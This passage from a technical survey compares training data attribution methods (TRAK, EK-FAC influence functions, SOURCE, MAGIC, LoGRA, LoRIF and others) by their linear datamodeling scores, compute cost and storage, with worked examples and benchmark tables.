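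The *dattri* benchmark supports Park and colleagues' result for TracIn more strongly than for influence functions. It defines TracIn with the gradient of the query's output instead of the query's loss, which removes one of TracIn's disadvantages in the 2023 test, and TRAK still did better. But the standard influence-function solvers needed too much time or memory for the larger models, so TRAK came first there partly because they were missing from the comparison. *dattri* also did not include EK-FAC.

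Deng and colleagues reported each method's best result from a small search over settings. They tried six damping values for most of the influence-function solvers, and two projection dimensions with no damping for TRAK. TRAK's lead on the MLP is therefore unlikely to be due to insufficient tuning of influence functions. The number of models is a better explanation, because TRAK's winning score there used 50 models.

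The running times show that leaving out curvature does not always save time. They cover only the attribution step because the library supplies trained models.

| Method | MLP on MNIST | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, final checkpoint | 9 s | 227 s |
| TracInCP, ten checkpoints | 86 s | 2,250 s |
| Influence function, LiSSA | 499 s | out of memory |
| Influence function, Arnoldi | 456 s | 733 s |
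| TRAK, one model | 2 s | 37 s |
| TRAK, 50 models | 68 s | 1,549 s |

On ResNet-9, one gradient dot product took six times as long as TRAK with one model, probably because TRAK compares compressed gradients. TracInCP took longer than TRAK with 50 models. But if those 50 models do not already exist, training them would take far more time than TRAK saves over TracInCP.

### What damping, projection and training time do to the LDS

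Both benchmarks used mostly standard settings, with little or no tuning. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) is the first large study of how much those settings matter. Its experiments vary one or two settings at a time and measure the LDS with 50 retrained models. They use an MLP on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

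In one of these experiments, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of an influence function that used the conjugate gradient solver. No single setting worked best everywhere. Gradients from the fifth pass over the data gave the best LDS on MNIST but a poor one on CIFAR-2. More training sometimes lowered the LDS, whereas in Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, TRAK's LDS kept rising through 25 passes. The study leaves the reason open.

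The best projection dimension k for TRAK also depends on the damping. Park and colleagues suspected that a smaller k can help by acting as regularisation, and the 2025 experiments support this. With k = 8,192 and little damping, TRAK did badly, but with well-chosen damping it achieved a better LDS than with smaller values of k. An experimenter who compares two values of k without damping can therefore pick the wrong one.

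Tuning the damping by its LDS requires dozens or hundreds of retrained models, which defeats the purpose of a method meant to avoid retraining. The 2025 study offers a way to choose it from the trained model alone. For a query with log-odds gradient ∇f and a candidate damping λ, the procedure computes

**ξ = t₂ / √(t₁ t₃), where tₖ = ∇fᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F ∇f**

F is the empirical Fisher matrix. The value of ξ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when λ is much larger than all the curvatures, because the damped matrix then scales every direction almost equally. The procedure averages ξ over some validation queries and picks the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5.

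Suppose F has two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the query's gradient is (1, 0.1). Without damping, ξ is 0.20. It rises to 0.50 at λ = 0.02 and 0.96 at λ = 0.1. The procedure would choose λ = 0.02, which is twice the smaller curvature, so it strongly damps the flat direction but hardly affects the steep one.

The theory behind this is incomplete. Under technical assumptions that do not always hold, the study proves that a little damping raises a version of the LDS based on Pearson correlation. It also derives a sufficient condition for more damping to help, but one side of that condition depends on retrained models. A threshold of 0.5, based on experiments, replaces that side, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In six settings, with both TRAK and an influence function based on F, the chosen damping generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the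 best value. Setting λ to a fixed percentile of the curvatures, such as the median, did not work consistently.

Simpler rules are still in use. Grosse and colleagues used a tenth of the average curvature, and *LoRIF* adapts this rule by averaging only over the directions with the highest curvature, because that worked well in tests.

A threefold change in score is enough to reverse some of the 2023 rankings. The scores of TracIn and influence functions differed by a factor of about 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, so different settings could easily have reversed their order. TRAK scored about seven times as high as influence functions on CIFAR-10 and nearly four times as high on QNLI. Park and colleagues had already used a damping of 0.01, the better of the two values in the 2025 example, though the best value may differ for their models. Better damping alone would probably not have closed the gap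 with TRAK while the influence function baseline used only the last layer. When two methods use the same layers and the same number of models, their scores can be close enough for the choice of damping to determine which scores higher.

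## SOURCE and MAGIC: following the effect of an example through training

TracIn ignores how later training steps alter an example's effect on the parameters, and TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions use only the finished model. Unrolling accounts for the whole training run by treating it as one long formula and differentiating the final parameters with respect to the weight of a single example. SOURCE approximates this derivative from a few checkpoints, and MAGIC computes it exactly for one run. Both usually take more computation than the other three methods, but they show how much accuracy those methods lose.

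### Unrolling three training steps

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses the examples 8, 10 and 6 once each, in that order. Each step moves θ halfway towards the current example, so θ goes from 0 to 4, then to 7, and ends at 6.5. The measured output is θ itself.

Without the 8, θ would stay at 0 in the first step, then move to 5 and end at 5.5. Removing the 8 therefore lowers the final value by 1. The step on the 8 moved θ by 4, but each of the two later steps halved that effect.

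| Example | Movement at its own step | Later steps | Fall in final θ if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

TracIn's scores are the movements in the second column, so it ranks the 8 first. Removing the 10 actually has the larger effect.

With many parameters, the halving becomes multiplication by a matrix. If Hₛ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step s, that step multiplies any earlier shift in the parameters by Jₛ = I − ηₛHₛ. For a run of T steps, numbered from 0, with batches of b examples, removing z shifts the final parameters by approximately

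**Σₜ (ηₜ / b) · J_{T−1} ⋯ J_{t+1} gₜ(z)**

The sum covers the steps that used z. Its dot product with the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training gives the predicted rise in that loss. TracIn in effect replaces every J with the identity matrix and takes the query's gradient at each step instead of at the end.

Unrolling accounts for the learning rate schedule and for when the run used each example, and it does not assume that training reached a minimum. But the standard calculation takes a lot of memory because it needs the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) that they knew of no exact unrolling for a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

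### How SOURCE shortens the calculation

SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues introduced, divides the run into a few segments, typically an early, a middle and a late one. Within each segment it averages the learning rate, the curvature and each example's gradient, and treats these averages as constant. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent. The long product of different matrices then becomes a power of one matrix, and the sum over steps becomes a geometric series with a closed form. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, SOURCE multiplies the part of an example's gradient that lies along a direction of curvature σ by

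**(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ**

The table shows this factor for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so ηK = 10. The gradients are assumed to stay constant, so TracIn multiplies every direction by ηK.

| Curvature σ | TracIn | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function, no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.95 | 1,000 |

SOURCE agrees with the influence function in the steep direction, where training has had time to settle, and with TracIn in the flattest direction, where later steps have barely reduced the example's effect. The influence function's factor of 1,000 describes where the parameters would end up after unlimited training, far beyond what 100 steps could reach.

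The SOURCE factor is close to 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which is the factor for a damped influence function. An influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and we can use the length of training to guide the choice of damping. Wang and colleagues used this rule in their ASTRA experiments, where it gave a damping of 0.0052 for a network trained on FashionMNIST for 20 passes, and 0.10 for one trained for three passes at a lower learning rate.

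With several segments, SOURCE also multiplies an early push by e^(−ηKσ) for each later segment, using that segment's values of η, K and σ. If another 100 steps followed in the example above, 99% of a push would remain along the flattest direction, 37% along the direction with curvature 0.1, and almost none along the steep one.

SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature and computes the curvature matrices and all the training gradients at every checkpoint. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment, so with three segments it takes about three times as much computation as EK-FAC. Both versions need intermediate checkpoints and a record of the learning rates. As Quirke and colleagues point out, many developers of open-weight models release only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can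 use such methods only on their own fine-tuning runs.

### SOURCE against the three cheaper methods

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on nine ordinary tasks: two regression problems, three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10), three text classification tasks for BERT, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText-2. For each task, they drew 100 random subsets and trained between 5 and 100 models on each. They computed every method's scores first from a single model and then from an attribution ensemble of ten.

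The conference version of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues) gives exact scores for FashionMNIST. The model was a small MLP trained on about 6,000 images. The table gives the LDS when half the data is removed. The 95% confidence intervals are at most 0.03 either way.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.03 | 0.04 |
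| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE with one model scored as well as EK-FAC with ten. If the ten models do not already exist, SOURCE takes less compute to reach that score because it needs only one training run.

TracIn gained almost nothing from averaging, so training noise is not its main problem. More checkpoints would probably not help much either. HYDRA is an unrolling method, and the fast version tested here uses the gradient from every step but sets the curvature to zero. It scored slightly below TracIn with six checkpoints. TracIn seems to lose more accuracy by ignoring how later steps change an example's effect on the parameters than it does from training noise or too few checkpoints.

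EK-FAC also beat TRAK, both with one model and with ten, whereas in the 2023 comparison TRAK did far better than influence functions restricted to the last layer. But TRAK was probably held back by its settings, which were a projection dimension of 4,096 and no damping for only about 6,000 training images. That is close to the point where TRAK's linear model can fit each image separately. When Wang and colleagues tried eight dimensions between 128 and 20,480 for TRAK on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, 512 worked best. The EK-FAC baseline was also handicapped, because its damping was only 0.00000001. Some of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from the damping built into its formula, although using three segments usually gave a better LDS than using one.

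SOURCE had the highest LDS on all the other ordinary tasks with one model, and on all but CIFAR-10 with ten. EK-FAC's extra assumptions about convolutional layers may explain that exception. Wang and colleagues used ASTRA to correct the curvature inside SOURCE and improved its LDS in most of their settings, so more accurate curvature estimates and unrolling can help together. The gain came from correcting the formula within each segment, and they found no clear gain from correcting the decay between segments.

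The methods ranked in mostly the same order when Bae and colleagues varied the share of data kept for training from 30% to 90%. When they removed only one example, every method's correlation fell sharply. They also tested influence functions on linear models, for which they could compute the exact optimum. There the correlation rose as they removed fewer examples, and it was still high when they removed only one. The drop for neural networks is therefore probably due to training noise in the retrained models.

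### Short runs and training in stages

SOURCE's advantage was largest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three passes. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, which they had beaten on the ordinary tasks. SOURCE also clearly beat influence functions on linear and logistic regression after a few passes, but the gap narrowed as training went on. Its advantage therefore depends on how far training has got and doesn't require a neural network.

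Two further tasks had two training stages. In one, a network learned from digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then from digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, it learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches, and then from paintings. The queries came from the second stage, and the experiment measured how removing first-stage data affected them. SOURCE gives each stage its own segment and applies the second stage's decay to the effects of the first. TRAK and influence functions cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues pooled the data for them. Across the four difficult tasks, SOURCE with one model typically beat the other methods with ten.

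They also tested top-ranked removal on several of the image tasks and one text task. For each task, they chose 100 test examples that five separately trained models all classified correctly. For each test example, they deleted the highest-scoring training examples in up to six increasing amounts and retrained three times for each amount, so each method required up to 1,800 retrained models. Removal based on SOURCE scores caused more of the test examples to be misclassified than removal based on any other method's scores, and the difference was again larger for short or staged training. SOURCE also came first on CIFAR-10, where it had not had the best ensemble LDS, so the two tests can rank methods differently.

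### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) repeats the training run and then works backwards through it, tracking how much a small change in the parameters at each step would alter the query's loss at the end of training. This avoids both the segments and the approximate curvature used in SOURCE.

In the three-number example, a small change in the final θ changes the output by the same amount, so the calculation starts with a sensitivity of 1:

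1. The step on the 6 moved θ by −0.5, so its contribution is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Going back through this step halves the sensitivity to 0.5.
2. The step on the 10 moved θ by 3 and contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The sensitivity falls to 0.25.
3. The step on the 8 moved θ by 4 and contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1.

One backward pass therefore gives the scores of all training examples for one query. For a real network, the sensitivity is a vector with one entry per parameter. If the optimiser is Adam, the vector also has entries for the running averages that Adam carries from step to step, so the derivative matches the optimiser used in training.

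The backward pass needs the model's state at every training step, but storing every state would take too much space. MAGIC stores a few and recomputes the rest as needed. For a run of T steps, it stores on the order of log T states and repeats on the order of T log T training steps. The paper's CIFAR-10 run had 600 steps, so about ten stored states would be enough. Quirke and colleagues added a version that stores on the order of √T states, or about 25 for this run, and whose computation grows in proportion to T.

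MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not cause a large change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures fail this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust theirs, for example by adding a small constant inside the square root in Adam's update. They also suggest starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but MAGIC then cannot measure the influence of data used in those steps.

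### MAGIC's accuracy and its cost per query

The tests covered three models: ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom trained a small adapter on about 300,000 instruction-following examples, and the queries were 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the LDS, with the loss on each query as the measured output.

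| Model, with 1% of data removed | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | about 0.25 at best |
| Gemma-2B | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's had the wrong order of magnitude. Quirke and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.983 on GPT-2 with their own implementation.

MAGIC's LDS fell somewhat as the share of removed data rose from 1% to 20%, while the baselines stayed below 0.4 throughout. The drop is expected because MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the slope at the full dataset, and that approximation becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

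Like TRAK and EK-FAC, MAGIC is a first-order method that adds up one score per example. It predicts the effect of removing 500 CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, so the first-order approximation and additivity cannot explain why TRAK and EK-FAC are less accurate in that test. Their scores must differ from the derivative that MAGIC computes.

Each query needs its own backward pass, which brings the total to three to five times the computation of one training run. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that this takes about 15 minutes on one A100. They estimate that TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for a single query, because both first have to process the whole training set and TRAK also averages over many models. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse that work for later queries, while MAGIC has to start again. At 15 minutes each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take MAGIC more than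 100 days.

### Predicting one run or the average run

MAGIC's scores are not directly comparable with the LDS values in earlier comparisons because the retraining was different. The usual test averages over random seeds, but Ilyas and Engstrom kept the initialisation and data order fixed so that only the removed examples could change the result. They call this single-model attribution.

If the seed is free to vary, the expected squared error of any prediction has two parts:

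**(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across seeds**

No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it comes from the seed, not the data. Fixing the seed removes the variance, so we can measure the effect of deleting 1% of the data without averaging over many runs, but it also changes the correct answer. Suppose a developer removes group A or group B from the training data and retrains with each of two seeds. The table shows how much the query's loss rises compared with training on all the data with the same seed.

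| Removed group | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Group A matters more to the model from seed 1, but group B matters more on average, so a method that predicts one of these effects perfectly would rank the groups wrongly for the other. TRAK's ensemble is meant to predict the average, so some of its shortfall in MAGIC's test may come from predicting a different quantity from the one the test measures. SOURCE is in between, since its derivation fixes the initialisation but averages over the order of the data.

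Someone investigating a mistake by a deployed model wants the answer for that particular run, while someone choosing data for the next model needs the average, because the next run will have a new seed. Even for the deployed model, the fixed-run answer describes an artificial kind of deletion, in which the removed examples get a weight of zero and all the others stay in their original batches. If a developer deleted the files and retrained from the start, the batches would normally change too.

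Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds gives predictions for the average run, though with ten seeds each query would take as much computation as 30 to 50 training runs. An average prediction cannot be converted into one for a specific model.

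## GPT-2 comparisons: accuracy against storage and time

Someone who has only a language model's final weights and its training text cannot use SOURCE or MAGIC, but can use EK-FAC or the methods that compress gradients as TRAK does. These methods all have to deal with very large gradients. GPT-2's attention and MLP layers have about 85 million weights, so at two bytes per number the gradient of one passage takes up 170 megabytes. WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, yields about 233,000 training passages of 512 tokens, and their gradients would fill 40 terabytes. EK-FAC recomputes the gradients for every new batch of queries, while the other methods compress them once and keep the compressed versions on disk.

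### Compressing one layer at a time

TRAK multiplies the whole gradient by one random matrix. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) points out that this matrix would take up 128 terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,000 numbers per compressed gradient. The paper's method, LoGRA, instead uses two small matrices per layer, one to shorten the layer's input vectors and the other to shorten its error vectors. It builds the compressed gradient from the outer products of the shortened vectors.

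In a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, shortening both vectors by a factor of 8 leaves them with 96 and 384 numbers. The compressed gradient then has 36,864 entries instead of 2.36 million, and the computer never has to form the full gradient. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the small matrices take about 1 gigabyte in total. Pruthi and colleagues had already described this two-sided projection for TracIn.

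LoGRA then builds a curvature matrix from each layer's compressed gradients, adds damping and inverts it. Like EK-FAC, it treats the layers separately, but it doesn't assume that inputs and errors are independent. Unlike TRAK, it uses a single model and the gradient of the loss, so it needs no separate weight 1 − c.

TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, uses the same projection with further corrections. Before projecting, it divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimiser tracks during training. After projecting, it multiplies both the query and training gradients by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix, so their dot product contains R⁻¹, as in an influence function. R combines statistics from the training and query gradients, which shrinks directions that all the queries share, such as those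 produced by the wording of a question template. Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to unit length.

LoRIF compresses LoGRA's gradients a second time. Shortening the vectors in the example by a factor of 4 instead of 8 preserves more information but gives a table of 192 × 768 = 147,456 numbers. LoRIF approximates this table by a sum of c outer products, which takes 960 numbers for c = 1 and 30,720 for c = 32. The layer's curvature matrix would still take up 87 gigabytes, so LoRIF keeps only the r steepest directions vᵢ, with curvatures σᵢ², and treats the curvature everywhere else as zero. With damping λ, the layer's score is

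**(1/λ) · [ g(q)·g(z) − Σᵢ σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ) · (vᵢ·g(q)) (vᵢ·g(z)) ]**

This starts from the gradient dot product and subtracts most of the part in steep directions. With r = 0, only the dot product remains.

### Accuracy, disk space and waiting time on WikiText-103

*LoRIF* compares these methods with EK-FAC on the same task. To measure the LDS, the experimenters trained five GPT-2 models on each of 100 random halves of WikiText-103 and used 487 validation passages as queries. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.01.

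| Method | LDS | Disk space | Time for 487 queries | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 7 hours |
| LoRIF, c = 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 6 hours |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s | 37 min |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s | – |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s | – |
| LoGRA, smaller projection | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s | 19 min |
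| LoRIF, c = 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s | 48 min |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s | – |

EK-FAC stores only its curvature statistics, so it needs little disk space, but it is slow because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. The projection methods computed these gradients during preparation, so they answer queries mostly by reading from disk. LoGRA spent about 96% of its scoring time loading gradients.

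For the same reason, the gradient dot product, which leaves out the curvature correction, took as long as LoGRA and used the same disk space, but its LDS was less than a fifth as high. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which studied how a small language model learns arithmetic, also found that the dot product's scores did not agree with the results of retraining, even though its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic passages among the most helpful and web text among the most harmful.

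Most of LoGRA's shortfall against EK-FAC seems to come from compression. Its LDS rose from 0.137 to 0.214 to 0.312 as the index grew from 36 to 144 to 575 GiB, with no sign of levelling off. A variant of LoRIF that kept its larger projection and simplified curvature matrix but stored the projected gradients in full reached an LDS of 0.388, about the same as EK-FAC's. However, its index took up 2.3 terabytes and scoring took 26 minutes.

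### When to recompute and when to store

On this dataset, EK-FAC is slower than LoGRA even for the first batch of queries, taking 27 hours in total compared with about 40 minutes. EK-FAC is more accurate and uses less disk space. These advantages matter most to someone who wants to trace a few important outputs as reliably as possible.

The difference in computing time between EK-FAC and LoGRA grows with the size of the model. When Choe and colleagues timed both methods on Llama-3 8B, EK-FAC scored 12 pairs of query and training passage per second, while LoGRA scored up to 79,000. They estimate that scoring 256 queries against a billion tokens of text would take EK-FAC 11,300 hours on an A100, or about $45,000 at the price they quote. At the speeds they measured, LoGRA would need about 60 hours to build its index and less than two hours to score the queries. The index takes up 3.5 terabytes,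 and storing it for a year would cost about $900 at their quoted price.

At the same rate, however, storing gradients for the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would take up about 50 petabytes. The library by Quirke and colleagues also lets users recompute gradients and discard each one after scoring, so storage doesn't limit how much text they can score.

LoRIF's second compression also takes extra time to prepare. Its smallest setting, which takes up 4 GiB, saves time overall compared with a similarly accurate LoGRA index only after nine batches of 487 queries. The most accurate setting in the table never saves time, because both its preparation and its scoring take longer than LoGRA's, but it improves accuracy and saves a little disk space.

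This comparison omits the original TRAK. Choe and colleagues also left it out of their GPT-2 test because it had no public implementation for language modelling, and it ran out of memory on their billion-parameter models. LoGRA's result is not a good substitute for TRAK's because LoGRA stored about 1.3 million numbers per passage in the 575 GiB setting, compared with TRAK's 4,000 in the language-model experiment by Park and colleagues, and did not average over an ensemble. The comparison therefore shows that EK-FAC predicts retraining better than TRAK's closest successors on GPT-2, but not by how much it would beat TRAK.

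### Deleting single passages and ranked groups

*LoRIF* also includes two experiments with more targeted deletions. The first used only 1,024 training passages. The experimenters picked 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initialisation and data order. The experimenters averaged both the measured effects and the attribution scores over the seeds to reduce training noise.

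The rank correlation between the scores of the 50 passages and their measured effects, computed for each query and then averaged, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. LoRIF also scored higher in the LDS comparison. A passage makes up over 200 times as much of a 1,024-passage dataset as it does of WikiText-103, so its effect is much easier to detect. The confidence intervals, about ±0.012, reflect the choice of queries but not the choice of the 50 passages. This test did not include EK-FAC.

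The second experiment used all of WikiText-103 and ten queries. For each query, the experimenters deleted either the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring passages, retrained with three seeds, and measured the change in the query's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means a worse prediction.

| Passages deleted | Highest, LoRIF | Highest, LoGRA | Lowest, LoRIF | Lowest, LoGRA |
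|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Both methods' rankings clearly separate helpful from harmful passages, and the two methods differ little. LoRIF's advantage for the highest-scoring passages is statistically clear only when a quarter of the data is removed, but for the lowest-scoring passages it is clear when 1% or more is removed.

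The changes also partly reflect shorter training. Every run made three passes over its data, so deleting a quarter of the passages also removed a quarter of the training steps. If a model trained for fewer steps predicts worse, this exaggerates the damage from deleting helpful passages and understates the benefit of deleting harmful ones. Deleting harmful passages lowered perplexity despite the shorter training, which makes that result the more convincing one. The comparison between LoRIF and LoGRA is fair because both lost the same number of steps. The experiment had no control with random deletions, which would have shown how much of the change came from shorter training.

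### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on smaller datasets

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, following the set-up of Ilyas and Engstrom, and computed the LDS for 50 queries from 400 retrained models. MAGIC had a near-perfect score in this set-up, which suits it by fixing the seed. SOURCE scored 0.387, EK-FAC scored 0.257, and TrackStar, which kept 1,024 numbers per layer, scored 0.184. EK-FAC also beat TrackStar on WikiText-103, but its scores in the two tests are not comparable because the *LoRIF* experiments on WikiText-103 averaged the outputs of five models for each subset.

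They advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that the available computing resources allow. That may not work for long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* used their implementation and found that the sensitivity MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per training step. At that rate, it grows about 90-fold over 1,000 steps. This makes scores for early data unreliable unless the user limits the growth or analyses short stretches of training.

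*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* tests how far stored gradients can be compressed. Its method, EOGP, first corrects each gradient for curvature with EK-FAC and keeps the part along the directions of highest curvature. It then finds the combinations of these directions along which the training gradients vary most. It stores only the sign of the gradient along each combination, plus one shared magnitude per layer. For example, it stores the values 0.9, −1.1, 1.0 and −0.8 as plus, minus, plus, minus and a magnitude of 0.95. A sign takes one bit instead of 16, so the same disk space holds about 16 times as many values. The query's gradient stays at full precision.

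The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-2 on the smaller WikiText-2 and allowed each method between 12 and 1,536 kilobytes of storage per passage. EOGP had a higher LDS at 96 kilobytes than LoGRA, LoRIF and GraSS had at 1,536 kilobytes. GraSS discards most entries before projecting. At 384 kilobytes, EOGP came close to uncompressed K-FAC, but uncompressed EK-FAC remained the most accurate of the methods that scale to large models. The comparison with LoRIF calls for caution because the experimenters wrote their own version of it and kept only 256 curvature directions, whereas the best setting on WikiText-103 kept 16,384.

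Keeping only the signs works for some methods but not others. At 96 kilobytes, the median correlation between one-bit and 16-bit scores was 0.92 for EOGP but 0.09 for LoGRA with random matrices.

The same paper's removal experiment, which deletes the passages with the highest summed scores, agrees with the LDS results. Across deletions of 50 to 300 passages, each repeated with five seeds, perplexity rose more after deleting the passages EOGP selected than after deleting those selected by the other compressed methods. The control deletes random passages and shortens training by the same amount. But each method produced a single ranking for all 50 validation passages together, so the experiment does not measure how well a method ranks passages for an individual query.

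### What replaces retraining at 7 to 70 billion parameters

Retraining hundreds of models of this size takes too much compute, so experimenters usually use the *tail-patch test* instead, which *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced. They train the finished model for one more step on a passage that a method ranks highly, then measure how much the probability of the query's target text rises. The original version averages this increase over the top ten passages. *LoRIF* trains on all the top passages in a single step, which is faster, following *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025).

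*LoRIF* applies the test to fine-tuning data for OLMo-3-7B (2.2 million examples) and Apertus-70B (3.8 million examples), with 1,000 queries each.

| Model and method | Tail-patch score | Disk space | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient dot product | 0.41% | 1,639 GiB | 781 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGRA | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small index | 0.50% | 81 GiB | 36 s |
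| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large index | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoGRA | 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large index | 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

Preparation took about 70 hours for the smaller model and 180 to 200 hours for the larger one. The percentages are not comparable between models, because the experimenters chose a different learning rate and number of passages for each.

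The tail-patch test adds data to a finished model, which is different from training without that data. Suppose a model learned a fact early in training from a single passage. By the end of training, the passage's gradient may be close to zero, so another training step on it changes little, even though the model might never have learned the fact without that passage. The test also ignores every passage below the top few.

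The test also favours the gradient dot product, which under plain SGD predicts the effect of one small step. The test therefore cannot show whether a curvature correction helps predict the effect of full retraining. On OLMo-3-7B, the dot product scored three quarters as high as LoGRA, but on GPT-2 its LDS was less than a fifth of LoGRA's.

Even so, corrected scores are often better. In the original experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model completed factual statements, and the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the most influential ones. TrackStar scored +0.90%, the dot product +0.35% and a single-model version of TRAK −0.02%. BM25, an ordinary keyword-search method, scored +0.41%. The paper attributes TRAK's failure largely to its margin gradient, which applied a correction per passage instead of per token, and to very large gradients, which TrackStar avoids by scaling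 them to unit length.

Changing the test can reverse such a result. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) counted any change in probability, up or down, for a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. TrackStar's top 20 passages changed the probability by 10%, BM25's by 68% and random passages by 9%. They left out the part of TrackStar's curvature matrix that comes from the queries, which may have hurt its result. They checked their version of the test by retraining, but only for four generated texts, all from models trained on books. Random passages are a useful control, and *STRIDE* (2026) builds them into the score by subtracting the change that a step on random examples causes.

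*LoRIF* justifies the test with evidence from GPT-2, where tail-patch scores rose roughly with the LDS across methods and settings. But most of those settings use the same approach with different amounts of compression, and representation similarity, which doesn't use gradients, lay furthest from this trend.

For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the one-bit projection paper uses a different substitute, agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, the methods that best reproduced EK-FAC's top 20 passages also tended to have the highest LDS, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across 28 configurations. Agreement with EK-FAC measures how much a compressed method loses relative to it, but a method that predicted the results of retraining better than EK-FAC would still lose points wherever the two disagreed.

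Retraining is still possible for large models when the training run is short. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned small adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

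## Removing one example: noise and the different questions methods answer

Most of the tests described so far remove hundreds of examples, or half the data, at once. But the formulas behind TRAK and influence functions are for removing a single example, and researchers first tested influence functions that way. The results looked good on small models but got worse as the networks grew.

### The early leave-one-out tests

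Koh and Liang found a close match between predicted and actual changes in loss for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They also tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, so they added a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. However, each retraining run started from the trained parameters and continued for 30,000 steps, which avoided the noise from a new initialisation.

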